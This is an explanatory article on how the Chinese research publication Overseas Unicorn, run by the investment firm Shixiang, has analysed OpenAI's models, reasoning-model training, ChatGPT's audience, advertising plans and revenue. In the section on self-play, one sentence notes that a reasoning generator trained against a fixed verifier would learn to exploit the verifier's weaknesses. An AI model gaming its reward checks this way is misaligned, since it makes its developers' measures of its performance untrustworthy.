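# Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) on OpenAI: its analyses of the models, products and business

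## Who publishes Overseas Unicorn and how it covers OpenAI

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is a Chinese-language research publication on technology companies, most of them outside China. In venture capital, a "unicorn" is a private company worth more than a billion dollars. The publication belongs to Shixiang (拾象), an investment firm in Beijing, and releases long articles through the messaging platform WeChat, along with an occasional podcast. It has repeatedly covered OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models, since at least March 2023, when it gathered founders and investors to discuss GPT-4, released days earlier.

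Shixiang calls the publication an "open-source" research platform, meaning that it gives its research away. In the podcast's description, the team behind 海外独角兽 said it had produced nearly 200 in-depth studies in three years, with analyses of more than 150 companies. The description is undated, but if the team wrote it for the podcast's launch in March 2023, the publication began around 2020, soon after the firm. F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a machine-written investor profile, dates the firm's founding to late 2019, and Altss' directory entry, *Shixiang*, also gives 2019.

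Li Guangmi (李广密) founded and runs Shixiang. According to F4 Fund, Li joined the technology team of the venture firm Sequoia China after graduating in 2015 and left to start Shixiang. The publication was the project of Penny, a co-founder of Shixiang. Siqi runs content for both the firm and the publication, Cage leads AI research and follows private companies, and Feihong covers public software and hardware companies. (Cage is probably Zhong Kaiqi, 钟凯祺, whom F4 Fund lists with the same title.) ZoomInfo's *Shixiang Tech*, a business directory entry, lists 11 to 50 employees. In a firm that small, largely the same people appear to write about OpenAI and look for investments.

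The intended audience is Chinese and already familiar with the industry. The podcast's stated aim is to close an information gap with Silicon Valley, and its guests are mostly founders, researchers and investors. Still, the producers don't assume that listeners know every term, and the notes to the first episode end with a glossary that includes "hallucination" and "Kubernetes", a tool for managing software on servers.

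### The firm's money and its holdings

According to F4 Fund, Shixiang's capital comes from Chinese technology entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own part of the global technology industry. The firm buys new shares from large private companies or existing shares from their shareholders, and rarely backs young startups. F4 Fund says Shixiang has invested over $1 billion in more than 20 companies, including ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), SpaceX, the games company Epic Games, and DeepSeek. F4 Fund also mentions a separate fund of roughly $500 million.

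DeepSeek matters most here because it develops language models in China that compete with OpenAI's. It took no outside money until 2026. Yicai's *Deepseek首轮融资规模约75亿美元，创始人梁文锋为最大单一出资方* (2026), citing a report by 36Kr, put its first funding round at about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and Shixiang's part at about 1.5 billion yuan. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) gave the same figure and added that most of the outside institutions hold their shares indirectly and cannot sell for five years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), chose the investors personally and invited most of them.

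Shixiang then seems to have invested again. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, went through company records in November and found that an entity linked to Shixiang owned about 3.35% of the partnership that apparently holds the second-round investors' shares. Liu doesn't say how much that stake cost, but Tencent, which has about 9.57% of the same partnership, reportedly paid some 10 billion yuan. At the same price, Shixiang's stake would have cost around 3.5 billion yuan, which is more than double its first investment and very large for a firm of its size.

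It is unclear whether Shixiang has ever owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. F4 Fund's profile lists no OpenAI stake, but it names only four of more than 20 companies, so the omission is weak evidence that Shixiang never held one. F4 Fund notes that Li has discussed Anthropic in public as part of a model portfolio, but does not count this as a confirmed holding.

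These holdings and Shixiang's other business interests could bias the publication's judgements in more than one direction. As a DeepSeek shareholder, Shixiang gains if investors come to believe that OpenAI's lead is narrow or costs too much to defend. Its stake in ByteDance, which has its own large-model team, gives it a similar interest. But in June 2024 Shixiang also launched AGIX, a stock index of about 50 companies with heavy exposure to AI, which it presents to investors as a way to profit from the technology. Excitement about a new OpenAI model helps that product. The podcast notes on o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, include a promotion for AGIX below the discussion of the model. Shixiang therefore has conflicting interests in how readers judge OpenAI's lead, but it benefits when they are enthusiastic about AI as a whole.

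A firm that depends on invitations from founders like Liang also has a reason to avoid harsh studies of companies it might want to invest in. That incentive is not evidence that anyone at Shixiang slanted an article. DeepSeek's first round closed in June 2026, so that stake cannot explain what the publication thought of OpenAI in 2023 or 2024. Influence on the April 2026 podcast episode is harder to rule out, since reports that DeepSeek was looking for outside money began that same month.

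### What it publishes on OpenAI

The publication treats OpenAI in several kinds of text, and the reader gets a different person's opinion in each.

Overseas Unicorn's most systematic articles are its company studies. The likeliest early example on OpenAI survives as a Coinlive repost, *OpenAI and AIGC Changing the human production paradigm leading to*. Overseas Unicorn very probably wrote it, because the title matches an article on the podcast's reading list, though the repost has no byline. The article treats the image generator DALL·E 2 as five months old and Stable Diffusion as one month old, which dates it to about October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. It opens with the AI-made picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, then explains why larger models had begun to produce convincing text and images. It goes through OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 onwards, discusses at length the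 startups building on such models, and closes with five forecasts. It says OpenAI was on the right road to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning a system that can do the range of tasks an average person can), but that companies selling applications might well bring investors better returns.

Event summaries are looser. On 19 March 2023, more than fifteen people discussed GPT-4 for three hours, among them Li, the founder of the Chinese AI company Mobvoi, and investors from several venture firms. The publication released an edited recording and written minutes, with a warning that the views were the guests' own. The warning matters because the episode's outline includes the idea that open source may be a "false proposition" for large models, yet three years later Shixiang invested in DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download.

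Overseas Unicorn also publishes interviews and what seem to be translations. The podcast's reading lists link to an article on an OpenAI founder's "AGI prophecy" and to another in which an OpenAI co-founder calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their answers) the secret weapon of superintelligence. Neither entry has a byline, and some of the work on those lists isn't Overseas Unicorn's own. In pieces like these, the optimism about OpenAI comes from its founders, though Overseas Unicorn chose to publish them.

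Li's opinions are most easily confused with the publication's in the periodic reviews. Between January and September 2024, Overseas Unicorn released four joint episodes with the podcast of Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist at Tencent News who previously worked at the magazine *Caijing*. In them, Zhang and Li discuss the state of the industry. Li gives his own opinions as the head of an investment firm, while the written notes are the publication's. In the notes on o1, the team claimed that the release had confirmed a guess about reinforcement learning that Li and Zhang had recorded two weeks earlier. The notes also link to a full text of the conversation and to an earlier study by the team on the same idea.

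The following items on OpenAI can all be traced to 海外独角兽 through its own feed:

- **30 March 2023:** the recording of the GPT-4 discussion, including a segment on OpenAI against specialised models.
- **5 January 2024:** Li and Zhang on the race of 2023, and on whether GPT-5 would arrive in 2024.
- **24 April 2024:** their review of the first quarter, from OpenAI's video model Sora to Meta's Llama 3. One topic is the danger for startups of chasing Sora.
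- **24 June 2024:** their half-year review, with a segment on why GPT-5 was taking so long and another on how the search startup Perplexity could survive against Google and OpenAI.
- **By mid-September 2024:** the written study *LLM 范式转移：RL 带来新的 Scaling Law* ("A paradigm shift for LLMs: RL brings a new scaling law").
- **14 September 2024:** the o1 episode and its text version.
- **17 April 2026:** four Shixiang employees on why the leading laboratories had turned to high-value work such as programming, with OpenAI's decision to shut down Sora and push its coding product Codex as one of the examples.

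The last of these came after a seven-month gap, and the hosts joked about their "once-a-year podcast". They also promised to share more of the firm's internal arguments on the podcast. Unlike the 2024 reviews, it has no outside journalist, so it is the closest on the list to a conversation inside the firm.

### OpenAI as the yardstick: the interview with Yang Zhilin

OpenAI also appears in articles about other companies, as the competitor to beat. The clearest case is a long interview, from around the start of 2024, with Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), who founded the Beijing startup Moonshot AI in March 2023. Its chatbot, Kimi, was known for accepting very long documents. Zhang Xiaojun also interviewed Yang, for Tencent News, and an English translation joins the two interviews, so they are easy to confuse. Zhang's interview is the source of the story in which Yang, one night in the United States, worked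 out that the company needed $100 million within months. Everything below comes from the Overseas Unicorn interview.

Four of the publication's questions name OpenAI and two more name a GPT model. The introduction presents the problem as how a new startup could surpass OpenAI, and gives Yang's answer as "tech vision", meaning that the person in charge has to make independent technical judgements early and act on them. The interviewer then cited an estimate that OpenAI was using at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train its next model, suggested that OpenAI perhaps cared less about users, and asked what Moonshot could do that OpenAI couldn't.

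Yang's reply divides the technology into three layers. The bottom layer is the basic recipe of training ever larger models to predict the next piece of text. Everyone uses it. OpenAI was ahead because it had spent four or five years on it, but Yang expected the followers to catch up gradually. The middle layer holds two unsolved problems: how to represent everything (a three-dimensional scene, all the files on a hard drive) in a form the model can process, and how to let models improve themselves once human-made data runs short. The top layer consists of abilities such as handling long documents, planning in several steps and acting as an agent. Yang argued that because the middle layer was still unsolved, some companies could get far ahead of others in the top one, which gave Moonshot its opportunity. If the technology had already settled, companies could only have competed as equals.

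Yang's evidence was Kimi's handling of long texts, which he said beat OpenAI's in many situations. For example, a recruiter could give Kimi 50 CVs and ask it to pick out the suitable ones. Yang gave no test results for this, and as a founder who needed investors, he was not a neutral judge. The interviewer objected that OpenAI had some long-context ability too. Yang answered that OpenAI did not yet use a user's past conversations to personalise the product, so ChatGPT would give much the same answer to the same question today and tomorrow. This was a fair description, but OpenAI could close the gap. By September 2025, Overseas Unicorn's own podcast notes described ChatGPT's new memory feature as part of a shift towards assistants that know their users.

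Yang was more cautious about GPT-4. Asked how long it would take to catch up with the model, he said a company could easily match its benchmark scores but would struggle to match its real performance, as Google had already shown. Training costs in the tens of millions of dollars did not frighten him. He said a challenger would never overtake OpenAI unless it formed a view of what GPT-5 and GPT-6 would look like and started building towards that at once, much as OpenAI had settled on its direction around 2018 and then worked on it for years.

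Near the end, the interviewer gave the publication's own view that the leading models were both better and cheaper, so the strong companies would get stronger and the market would probably shrink to a few of them. Yang, the founder of a one-year-old startup, partly agreed. He said the top company would have an outsized advantage for about five years, but in fifty years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity.

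## From the GPT models to the o-series: how it judged OpenAI's technical lead

OpenAI's early lead came from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers found that models improved by a predictable amount when they added computing power, text or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. syhya (2025), a Chinese-language technical blog, gives the basic form of the law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020:

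y = a × (1/x)^p

Here y is the model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. x is whatever the developer increases (parameters, data or computing power), and a and p are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The formula holds as long as the other two inputs aren't in short supply. If p is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89, an 11% cut. The results fall on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes.

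This predictability helped OpenAI in two ways. OpenAI could use small experiments to estimate how well a much larger model would perform, which made building the larger model less risky. And because each further cut in the loss takes ten times the resources of the last, poorer competitors eventually drop out. That is one reason to expect, as Overseas Unicorn did, that the strong companies would get stronger. But the formula also works for anyone with enough chips and text, which supports Yang Zhilin's expectation that OpenAI's followers would catch up.

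When Li Guangmi and Zhang Xiaojun released their half-year review in June 2024, GPT-4 was fifteen months old and OpenAI had not released GPT-5. They discussed a possible explanation in their next conversation.

### The turn to reinforcement learning

In their fourth review, Li argued that pretraining might be reaching a limit and that the leading laboratories were turning to self-play reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries to solve problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Strictly speaking, self-play is RL in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did.

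Li made this argument around the end of August 2024. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September, according to Papernotes' *OpenAI o1*. The title of Overseas Unicorn's written study refers to "a new scaling law", which is a stronger claim than Li's. If RL has its own scaling law, developers can keep making predictable progress by adding compute to RL, even after gains from pretraining slow down.

Li's guess was less daring than its timing suggests, because rumours about the model, nicknamed "Strawberry", had spread online well before the launch. Cao Yu (曹宇), who worked at Alibaba, recalled one in *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, a long technical essay written just after the release (and not Overseas Unicorn's). The rumour was that OpenAI had a model that used self-play to reason better, and could therefore count the r's in "strawberry". So Li was repeating a guess that others had already made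 about OpenAI. Li's bolder claim was that the whole field was changing direction. The route had not been obvious even inside OpenAI. Ilge Akkaya, who had worked there for five and a half years, told Sequoia Capital of having been wrong several times about the path to AGI, and of having once expected it to run through robotics.

At least one Chinese commentator was less impressed. In an article that Wenxuecity (2024) carried on 14 September, two days after OpenAI announced o1, the commentator accepted that the model had moved attention from larger pretraining runs to more computation at answer time. But they thought the new method worked only in a limited range of subjects, mainly those with strict reasoning and fixed answers, and saw little benefit yet for people building AI applications.

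### How o1 works

OpenAI withheld its training method, so outsiders know only the outline. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, described a system that OpenAI had trained on long chains of reasoning with a great deal of reinforcement learning. This training starts from a pretrained model. The model receives a problem, often one with an answer that a computer can check, and writes out its reasoning before answering. A right answer earns a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Over many rounds, the model develops habits that tend to produce right answers, such as testing an idea on a second case or going back when an approach fails.

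Cao goes through one of OpenAI's own demonstrations in detail, and it shows these habits. The model received a line of apparent gibberish beginning "oyfjdnisdr", was told that it meant "Think step by step", and had to decode a second line in the same cipher. It first found that every coded word was twice as long as the real one. Taking every other letter didn't work, so it split the words into pairs of letters and converted the letters to their positions in the alphabet. The first pair, o and y, gave 15 and 25. It added them and got 40, but the correct letter was t, the 20th. After a few more failed attempts, it tried the average, which is 20. It checked this rule on the next pair (f and j are 6 and 10, which average 8, or h) and then decoded the message as "There are three Rs in strawberry." By Cao's count, the reasoning ran to about 2,950 words.

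A model that reasons at this length needs more test-time compute, the computing power used to produce an answer. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more RL during training and with more time to think when answering. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gives a typical example of the second effect in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much test-time compute raised a model's score from roughly 20% to 80%, so each tenfold increase added about 30 points. If an answer cost one cent at 20%, it would cost ten cents at about 50% and a dollar at 80%. Ord found almost the same rate of improvement for Anthropic's first reasoning model, but some combinations of model and test levelled off below 80% or improved more slowly.

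Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute. That is four tenfold increases in training for the same 60 points, or about 15 points each. The first few increases were practical for OpenAI because it had started with so little RL. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon, after which most further gains from RL would require ever longer answers.

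These estimates are uncertain because OpenAI's successive models differ in more than the amount of RL, and outsiders can't separate the effects. Developers can also collect a model's long solutions, keep the correct ones and train the next model on them, so that it reaches the same answers with less computation. The need for extra computation at answer time may therefore be temporary for any given problem.

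### Was self-play needed?

Cao thought that OpenAI had probably used something close to real self-play. In Go, finding a good move is hard but judging the result is easy. With language models, checking is the hard part, because even a small model can write endless pages of supposed proof of a famous theorem, and each line has to be checked. Cao therefore proposed a generator that writes the reasoning and a verifier that criticises it, with training improving both together. If only the generator improved, it would learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Cao expected the system to explore many lines of reasoning in a guided search when answering. The essay presented all this as speculation, and the Wenxuecity article offered a different guess, that o1 did not use Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known method of guided search.

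In January 2025 two Chinese companies matched o1's published results with a much simpler method. DeepSeek's R1 equalled o1 on mathematics and programming benchmarks. For each question, the training program had the model write a group of answers, marked them by fixed rules, and compared each mark with the group's average. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores none, a group with two right answers out of eight averages 0.25. The program then pushes the model towards the two right answers and away from the six wrong ones. The method uses no opponent and doesn't require training a verifier alongside the model.

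The second model was Kimi k1.5, from Yang's Moonshot AI. According to ThakiCloud, it too matched o1 with a fairly simple form of RL. Moonshot used neither Monte Carlo tree search nor a value network (a second network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt is going).

These results don't reveal what OpenAI did inside o1, but they show that strict self-play wasn't needed to reach its level. Whether that counts against Li depends partly on what "self-play" means. A table in Cao's essay puts o1 next to AlphaGo under "self-play" and contrasts them with models that imitate human examples or learn from human ratings. By that loose standard R1 also qualifies, since it learned from its own attempts. Li's main claim, that the leading laboratories were turning to RL, was right. But the difference between strict and loose self-play matters for judging OpenAI's lead. Cao's design needed two or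 three models working together and would have been expensive to copy, so anyone who believed in it had reason to expect rivals to struggle for a long time.

Strict self-play may still be useful where no computer can check the answers. In *SPELL*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Yang, Shen and colleagues had one model set questions about long documents, answer them and judge the answers. They chose this method because reliable human labels were scarce and simple text comparison often misses that two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

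### Did pretraining stall?

The best evidence for Li's other claim came in early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest and best chat model yet and a further step in scaling up pretraining. Users were not very impressed. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka took the muted reaction to GPT-4.5 and to Meta's Llama 4 as a sign that developers were approaching the limits of what more size and data alone could do, and contrasted both models with o1's successor, o3, which according to OpenAI staff had used ten times as much training compute as o1 and was clearly better.

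A disappointing launch is weaker evidence of a limit to pretraining than it seems, though. The scaling law predicts the loss on unseen text, and users may hardly notice an 11% cut in that loss during a conversation. GPT-4.5 could have matched the prediction exactly and still have disappointed paying users. Pretraining at that size would then be poor value, but it wouldn't necessarily have reached a limit.

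SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, had offered a different reading in December 2024. It agreed that pretraining faced obstacles, including a shortage of data and the difficulty of keeping huge clusters of chips running. But it expected developers to combine several scaling laws, with pretraining as only one source of improvement. Later events fit this view better than a simple switch from pretraining to RL. RL can only reward good answers that a model sometimes produces, so it works best on a strong pretrained model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reported that laboratories were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining in June 2025. Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K2, had a trillion parameters and also went through extensive RL.

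The "new scaling law" in the title of Overseas Unicorn's study has held up less well. *The Art of Scaling RL Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, measured how a model's success rate changes as its developer uses more computing power for RL. It found an S-shaped curve described by three numbers: the ceiling, how efficiently computing power produces progress, and the midpoint of the climb. The researchers could forecast the rest of a run after about 1,500 GPU-hours, and one forecast stayed accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. So progress in RL is predictable, as the title implied, but the gains from each training recipe eventually level off. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, considered such curves very far from the pretraining power law and useful mostly for choosing between designs.

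Developers also could not keep increasing RL compute at the early pace. The research group Epoch AI calculated that if they kept multiplying it by ten every few months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. Overseas Unicorn was right that RL had opened a new way to improve models, but early progress was fast partly because developers had previously used so little compute for RL.

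### How long OpenAI led in reasoning

OpenAI's lead on public benchmarks lasted about four months, from o1's announcement in September 2024 to the release of R1 and k1.5 in January 2025. Its real lead was somewhat longer, because it had previewed o3 in December 2024, before either Chinese model came out, and released it in April 2025. Yang's warning about GPT-4, that benchmark scores are the easy part to match, also applies here.

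State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Chinese models had reached the top five on broad leaderboards, but none had held first place long enough to change how the market saw them. This fits Yang's expectation of gradual catching up better than Overseas Unicorn's view that the strong would get stronger. Overseas Unicorn may still be right that only a few companies will survive, since a rival can close the technical gap and then run out of money.

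### o3, tools and the independent agent companies

With o3, OpenAI began to compete more directly with companies that build agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Many of these companies had written software around someone else's model to decide when to search the web, run a program or try again, and that software is worth less if the model makes these decisions well itself. In April 2025 OpenAI presented o3 and the smaller o4-mini as its first reasoning models that could use and combine all the tools in ChatGPT, and said it had trained them to judge when and how to do so. The models use the tools while they reason, and OpenAI's system card gives the examples of cropping an image to see a detail, searching the web and analysing data with a short Python program.

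The gains were large on some tests. With access to Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 98.4%, although OpenAI warned against comparing these scores directly with those of models without tools. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged o3 only modestly more intelligent than its predecessors and thought its real strength was using tools, combining them and persisting with a task.

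Overseas Unicorn had been following this kind of threat since before o3, and two of the products it discussed, Sora and Codex, offer conflicting evidence about it. Startups that stayed out of video generation avoided competing with OpenAI, which later left that market. With Codex, OpenAI had entered programming, where independent companies were already established.

Those companies did not collapse when o3 appeared. Two months later, Caixin's *How Will AI Agents Transform Everyday Work and Life?* (2025) reported that venture firms and large technology companies were investing in agents faster. Demand for Manus, an agent from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, was so high that invitation codes for its overseas version sold for thousands of yuan. Investors' enthusiasm is poor evidence that a business will last, and Caixin also described fierce price competition.

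The coding company Cursor offers a better test, because it competes with Codex. According to Fortune (2026), users discovered that Cursor's Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and a co-founder later admitted that the company should have said so from the start. An independent company could compete with OpenAI by developing a rival's open model further, without paying for its own pretraining run.

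## ChatGPT, revenue, computing costs and Microsoft: how it judged OpenAI's business

In a note to Overseas Unicorn's summary of the AGI-Next conference, dated 14 January 2026, Shixiang predicted that OpenAI would become the next Google and Claude the Microsoft of the AI era. This was the publication's clearest prediction about OpenAI as a business. Google earns most of its money from advertising to people who use its services for free, while Microsoft sells software mainly to companies. Chinese investors call these two kinds of business "To C" (to consumers) and "To B" (to businesses).

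The premises came from one of the speakers, Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent. Yao argued that most consumers rarely need the strongest model and gain more from one that knows their circumstances. A person who asks where to eat tonight, for example, is better off with a model that knows their tastes and budget than with one that is good at mathematics. Companies, however, pay extra for reliability. If a strong model gets nine tasks in ten right and a cheaper one gets six, employees using the cheaper model have to find and redo four tasks instead of one, and their time can easily cost more than the company saves on the model.

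Shixiang cited the two companies' health products as an example of the split. ChatGPT's is for individuals, who can connect their medical records and ask about them, while Claude's is mainly for organisations such as hospitals and insurers. This slightly overstates the difference, because OpenAI announced a version for hospitals in the same month.

The publication had described a similar split sixteen months earlier, around the start of September 2024, when Cage and a colleague, hanbo, compared OpenAI's year with Anthropic's in an article that Huxiu reposted. They thought OpenAI cared most about making models cheaper and adding voice and images, while Anthropic concentrated on reasoning, especially writing code. Users whose comments they collected praised GPT-4o as fast and good value but found it weak at complex reasoning and programming, and some thought it worse on specialist questions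 than the early GPT-4. ChatGPT's traffic still jumped when OpenAI released the model.

This supports Yao's view of consumers, though not conclusively. Free ChatGPT users had been using the older GPT-3.5, so for them GPT-4o was much stronger as well as more convenient.

### ChatGPT's audience

Cage and hanbo estimated that about 230 million people a month were using ChatGPT on the web by June 2024. Visits in May were 40% above the previous record, set in May 2023, and June's were another 15.6% higher, or about 1.6 times the old record. Visits had fallen over the summer of 2023. Cage and hanbo thought GPT-4o had prevented a repeat, partly because voice and images made ChatGPT useful outside work.

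The June total of 290 million visits is probably too low by a factor of ten. It would mean that each user visited little more than once that month, whereas 2.9 billion would mean about 13 visits each.

By January 2026 ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users, according to The Information. That is about four times the 2024 estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one counts monthly visitors and excludes people who used only the mobile app. ChatGPT clearly had the kind of audience an advertising business needs.

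ChatGPT was also losing ground to Google. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT市场份额下滑,竞争对手正在缩小差距*, cited figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. The share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. ChatGPT's web traffic fell in absolute terms too, by 5.59% in December 2025, while Gemini's grew by 28.38%.

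In 2024 Cage and hanbo had mostly considered the threat ChatGPT posed to Google's search business. They cited a survey of more than 1,000 consumers by the research firm ISI, in which the share who named ChatGPT as their preferred search engine rose from 1% in June to 8% in August, while Google's share fell from 80% to 74%. They concluded that ChatGPT was beginning to change people's search habits, but noted that Google still had over 91% of the search market. They didn't discuss how Google might respond with its own chatbot, which is now the most obvious threat to OpenAI's position with consumers.

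### Advertising

The 2024 article was more sceptical about the value of a large audience. Cage and hanbo argued that the AI product with the most traffic would not necessarily create the most value, and that the difficulty of the tasks a product could complete mattered more. They said they were assuming that advertising would not be the final business model of the AI era. Shixiang effectively dropped that assumption for consumer products when it called OpenAI the next Google.

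OpenAI set out its plans for advertising on 16 January 2026, two days after Shixiang's note. It would test ads with people on the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT (Burch 2026, *Artificial Influence*). The prediction was less perceptive than the timing suggests, since The Information wrote that ads in ChatGPT had "long been in the cards". Most users didn't pay, and advertising was the obvious way to earn money from them.

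The advertising test started well but on a tiny scale. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in under two months it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI's total annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $25 billion in February, so advertising made up roughly 0.4%. Even if advertising had grown tenfold by July, to $1 billion a year, it would have been only 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had reached $40 billion by then. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gets about three quarters of its revenue from advertising. The Daily Upside put Google's ad sales at more than $80 billion a quarter, or $100 million about every three hours.

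OpenAI's forecasts are much closer to Shixiang's prediction. According to Axios, the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, a total of $191.5 billion. In January, The Information had reported a projection of $110 billion through 2030 from all users who don't pay, apparently including shopping revenue. So OpenAI seems to have raised its forecast by more than 70% within three months, when it had very little evidence from actual sales. It was also raising money and preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to be optimistic.

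Even if OpenAI meets these targets, its business will depend less on advertising than Google's. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI expected total revenue of $280 billion in 2030. Advertising would then make up about 36% of revenue, half the proportion at Alphabet.

### Selling to companies

OpenAI has grown faster by selling to businesses than by selling ads. On 22 January 2026, eight days after Shixiang's note, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in the past month. The advertising test later took nearly two months to add a tenth as much. Deep News' *OpenAI CEO Reveals $1 Billion ARR Growth Last Month* quoted Altman as saying that people mostly think only of ChatGPT when they mention OpenAI.

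OpenAI's revenue mix then shifted further. In late 2025, Efrati and Muppidi wrote in *OpenAI’s $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem* that ChatGPT was approaching $10 billion in subscription revenue, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's revenue that year. By mid-August 2026, business customers accounted for more than half of revenue, according to Sacra's company profile *OpenAI*. Google also sells to companies through its cloud service, but that is a much smaller part of its revenue. Shixiang's prediction therefore fits ChatGPT better than OpenAI as a whole.

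The other half of the prediction has held up better. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 to over $27 billion, slightly more than OpenAI had in February. Anthropic reached that level without a consumer product nearly as popular as ChatGPT, as one would expect if companies pay well for better models.

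The comparison with OpenAI is inexact because the two companies count revenue differently. The State of AI explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI reports something closer to what remains after the provider takes its share. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue, while subtracting the provider's share gives $80. This difference may account for some of Anthropic's lead in the spring.

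OpenAI's revenue growth then accelerated, and You and Bye put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion by late August, three times the level of a year earlier. When Anthropic published its accounts in October before listing its shares, analysts told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, that OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue could be advantages. ChatGPT's audience may still prove very valuable, but little of OpenAI's recent growth has come from advertising.

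### Falling costs and a poor business

In 2024 Cage and hanbo were optimistic about the cost of running models but not about the business of selling them. They wrote that costs had fallen 150-fold between the first GPT-4 and 4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. They didn't show their calculation, but the number matches OpenAI's price list. Developers originally paid $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens (short pieces of text) and $60 for it to write a million. For 4o-mini they paid 15 cents and 60 cents. These prices had fallen 200-fold and 100-fold, which averages to 150. The figure therefore measures what customers paid, which can fall faster or slower than OpenAI's own costs.

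They gave several reasons why costs really were falling. For instance, developers who could wait up to 24 hours for an answer paid half price, because the delay let OpenAI group requests of similar length. Servers waste capacity when they process long and short requests together. OpenAI had also changed how its models split text into tokens, so a Chinese sentence that once took 34 tokens now took 24. Cage and hanbo thought the cost of GPT-4o might fall by another factor of ten.

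But Cage and hanbo expected people to bring harder tasks as models improved, so the cost of serving each customer might rise even as the cost per token fell. If the price of a token falls tenfold and a task needs twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The long reasoning of models such as o1 soon made this a practical problem. Model companies would also find it hard to raise their prices.

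For these reasons they judged the business much worse than internet advertising or software subscriptions. Once a software company has built its product, serving one more customer costs almost nothing, and customers tend to stay for years. They compared a model company to a traditional retailer managing its stock. If the model company uses too many of its chips for training, customers can't use the product, much like a warehouse full of unsold goods. If it uses too many to answer customers, its models fall behind and it has too little worth selling.

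Cage and hanbo gave no estimate of OpenAI's revenue, gross margin or total computing bill, so later figures can only test their reasoning. The best support for it comes from OpenAI itself. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave the following figures:

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
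|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The last column is derived from the other two. OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity grew at almost the same rate. Friar presented this as encouraging, since revenue had risen with computing power. But a successful software company expects its revenue to grow much faster than its spending on servers. Some of OpenAI's capacity went to research, so the figures don't show what it cost to serve each customer.

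Other figures count against the suggestion that serving customers would become more expensive. Zhitong Finance's *OpenAI's computing power profit margin reached 70%, supporting the $830 billion valuation* (2025) relayed a media report on an internal OpenAI measure, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models for paying users. This share rose from 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, even though OpenAI introduced reasoning models during that period.

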